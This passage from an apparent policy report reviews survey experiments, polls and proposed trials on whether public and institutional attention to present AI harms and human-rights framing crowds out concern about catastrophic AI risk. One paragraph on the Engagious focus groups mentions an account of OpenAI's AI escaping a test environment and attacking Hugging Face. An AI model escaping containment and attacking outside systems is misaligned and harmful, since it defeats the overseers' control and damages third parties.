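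An early humanitarian rule therefore did not prevent a stronger security regime from developing, but the stronger regime took more than seventy years to follow. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 and still have not established inspections. Neither delay shows that the humanitarian rule was the obstacle. The United States, for example, resisted biological inspections because of concerns about trade secrets.

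Wasil and colleagues identify features that helped the stronger regimes attract members. The IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation both support peaceful uses of the technology they inspect. The IAEA also guarantees 13 of the 35 seats on its board to countries with advanced nuclear technology. An international AI agency could give the United States and China similar weight. This would make it less equal than a treaty drafted by a majority in the General Assembly, but the two main developers would have more reason to accept inspectors.

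## Experiments on public concern about AI risks

Diplomatic records show which treaties governments negotiated, but not whether concern about one danger reduced concern about another. Such crowding out could begin with the public. If people who hear about biased software then care less about catastrophe, politicians have less reason to act on it. Survey experiments can test whether this happens, but the most relevant one on AI tested the opposite claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

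### What headlines about catastrophe did

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 American and 1,500 British participants, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses beforehand, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

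Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either the catastrophic risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated possible outcomes in up to three ways. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant the chance of an outcome within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it occurred. The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so they measured those separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third.

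The headlines about catastrophe had these effects:

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
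| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, because testing many will turn up some false positives.

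The headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign that they distracted people from those harms was the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe, but rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

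Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. Five headlines are little exposure compared with months of news coverage. The participants came from an online panel that the researchers balanced for ideology and gender, so they may differ from the public in other ways. They could also rate both kinds of risk highly, so their answers don't show how a minister with limited time would choose between them.

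### What headlines about present harms did

The important question for rights-based rules is whether news about present harms makes people care less about catastrophe. The experiments could test this because some participants saw only headlines about immediate harms. The article's main text plots the third experiment's average ratings for all four groups, but it does not estimate or discuss how those headlines affected concern about catastrophe, so it offers little evidence either way.

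A small effect would also be hard to detect in these data. On the ten-point scale, the 0.31-point rise in AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe had an unadjusted p-value of 0.04, which implies a standard error of about 0.15. If the group that read about immediate harms was of similar size, the experiment could not reliably distinguish a fall of 0.2 or 0.3 points from no change. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data and code, so another researcher could estimate the effect without a new survey.

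The published result may not hold in reverse. People who read about extinction may easily remember a story about a biased recruitment tool, but those who read about the tool may decide that AI is a familiar kind of problem that courts can handle. The experiment also compared topics rather than legal terms, so it cannot show what happens when a speaker calls biased software a human rights violation.

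### Limited worry and limited attention

The fear of distraction resembles an older hypothesis in psychology, the "finite pool of worry". It holds that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues tested this in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), using the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment because it suddenly gave people something new to worry about.

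Researchers found limited evidence that worry is finite. Worry about COVID-19 was positively related to worry about climate change, and data from a large American sample followed over time confirmed the main results. Some people saw the two threats as connected, but that did not fully explain the relationship. Anxiety about one danger may make people more likely to fear another. The results for attention were different, and the researchers concluded that it may be limited.

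Worry about one AI risk might spread to another even more easily, because discrimination and loss of control can involve the same companies and models. But people's attention is limited, so one risk could still crowd out another. A survey that measured only fear would not detect this, because a voter may remain afraid of losing control of AI while reading, talking and writing to politicians only about deepfakes.

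### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

A second kind of study tests which messages would make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling. This method forces people to make trade-offs, which ordinary rating scales do not.

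Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children came second and had the most consistent results. Existential risk scored lowest overall, although respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-assisted biological attack would also be a catastrophe, so these messages may have scored higher than existential risk because people respond better to a specific weapon than to extinction in general.

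The ranking is less encouraging for rights campaigners than it first seems. Respondents tended to choose inequality and existential risk as the least persuasive themes, and inequality was probably the theme closest to non-discrimination law. The study also did not test whether presenting child protection as a human right strengthens or weakens a message.

The ranking also compares the messages only with one another, so a message that finishes last might still persuade some people. The study had no control group that saw no messages. Respondents said which message would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician, but the researchers did not observe whether anyone did. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with political action.

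Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use these concerns to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, public anger about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers to check whether a model can help with biological weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this strategy with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into one political cause.

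The argument depends on which rules people demand. An auditor who can already inspect a model for harm to children has much of the legal access needed to inspect it for dangerous biological capabilities, though not the expertise. An age limit on chatbots gives a regulator no powers that could be reused for catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns could stall at such measures. The EU's 2026 bans on systems that make abusive sexual images were similarly narrow and left the rules on testing frontier models unchanged.

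More recent work suggests that campaigners can move from present harms to catastrophe within a single message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants heard first about jobs, privacy and harm to children, then about catastrophe, and then about possible rules, including safety tests, incident reports and an emergency off-switch. In the first round, participants supported the rules whether or not catastrophe worried them.

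Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, did not convince the conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's AI had escaped a test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Danger from AI now seemed real to people who might earlier have dismissed it as scaremongering. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script and had no control group, so it cannot tell how much of the difference came from the incident. The focus groups still give some reason to doubt that hearing about present harms first necessarily weakens interest in extreme ones.

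### Worried voters with other priorities

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous agents doing so. Question wording can change such figures considerably, but Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

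Many voters also want regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% thought the government had done too little, including 53% of Republicans. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that 1,007 likely voters preferred compulsory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The survey described the standards as stopping advanced AI from creating biological weapons or evading human control. That description may have raised support, but the margin is very large.

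Far fewer people treat AI as a political priority than worry about its risks. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters expected extinction but did not name AI, about 2% did both. That is roughly one in 13 of those who expected extinction, so they were hardly more likely than other voters to name AI.

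AI risks competed for public attention mainly with issues outside AI policy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities before the November elections. In another survey, covered in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. If campaigners stopped talking about discrimination, public attention could easily shift to household bills instead of frontier models.

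### Legislators, editors and funders

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when an issue is a low priority for the public, officials and organised interests have more influence over the result. A committee chair's attention may then matter more than the public's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, says that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether it affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

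No comparable experiment on legislators, editors or funders appears to exist. Unlike survey respondents, these groups have to divide resources that are fixed in the short run. For example, a committee with ten days for hearings cannot give six to discrimination and six to loss of control over AI. A foundation that has committed its annual budget to legal aid must wait until the next year's budget to fund model testing.

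Researchers could look for crowding out by counting hearings, news stories and grants, but they would have to consider totals as well as shares. Suppose a newspaper doubles its coverage of AI discrimination from 50 articles a year to 100 and triples its coverage of extreme risk from 20 to 60. Discrimination's share falls from 71% to 63% even though the number of articles about it has doubled. Extreme risk has crowded out discrimination only if the newspaper would have published more than 100 articles on discrimination without the extra ones on extreme risk, and a simple count cannot establish that.

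### A direct test of human rights language

Researchers could recruit 4,800 adults to match one country's population and randomly assign each to read one of four short news articles. Three would describe the same case of welfare software wrongly stopping payments to disabled people.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Control | A council adopts software that schedules road repairs |
| Plain harm | The welfare software makes errors and leaves people without money |
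| Rights | The same errors violate people's rights to social security and equal treatment |
| Rights law | The rights article, plus news that parliament has passed a law requiring human rights assessments of AI |

Participants would then divide 100 hours of a parliamentary committee's time among six subjects: present harms from AI, extreme risks from AI, healthcare, living costs, crime and climate change. The main outcome would be the hours they gave to extreme risks, which the survey would define as AI helping to cause mass death or escaping human control. Because the total is fixed, any extra time for present harms would have to come from other subjects, and the allocations would show which ones. Participants could also divide a small real donation among charities working on different problems, and repeat the hours exercise two weeks later.

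Comparing the rights group with the control group would measure the overall effect of a rights story on support for work on extreme risks. Comparing the rights group with the plain harm group would isolate the effect of the rights language. The fourth group would test whether people who hear about a new rights law conclude that the government has dealt with AI.

If answers had a standard deviation of 15 hours, a study with 1,200 people in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting a two-hour difference between two groups. The margin of error would be about 1.2 hours either way, so an estimated difference close to zero would rule out a two-hour loss. The researchers should register the comparison between the rights and control groups as the main test before collecting any data.

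A second trial could test whether offering officials a briefing on AI and human rights affects whether they accept a later one on testing frontier models. Researchers would randomly assign 400 legislative offices to be offered a real briefing on either AI and human rights or road safety. They would assign whole offices because colleagues share information and calendars. A month later, they would invite every office to the briefing on frontier models and compare acceptance rates between the two groups. If about one office in five normally accepted, the trial could reliably detect only a change of at least about 11 percentage points, so researchers would need to include several parliaments to find a smaller effect.
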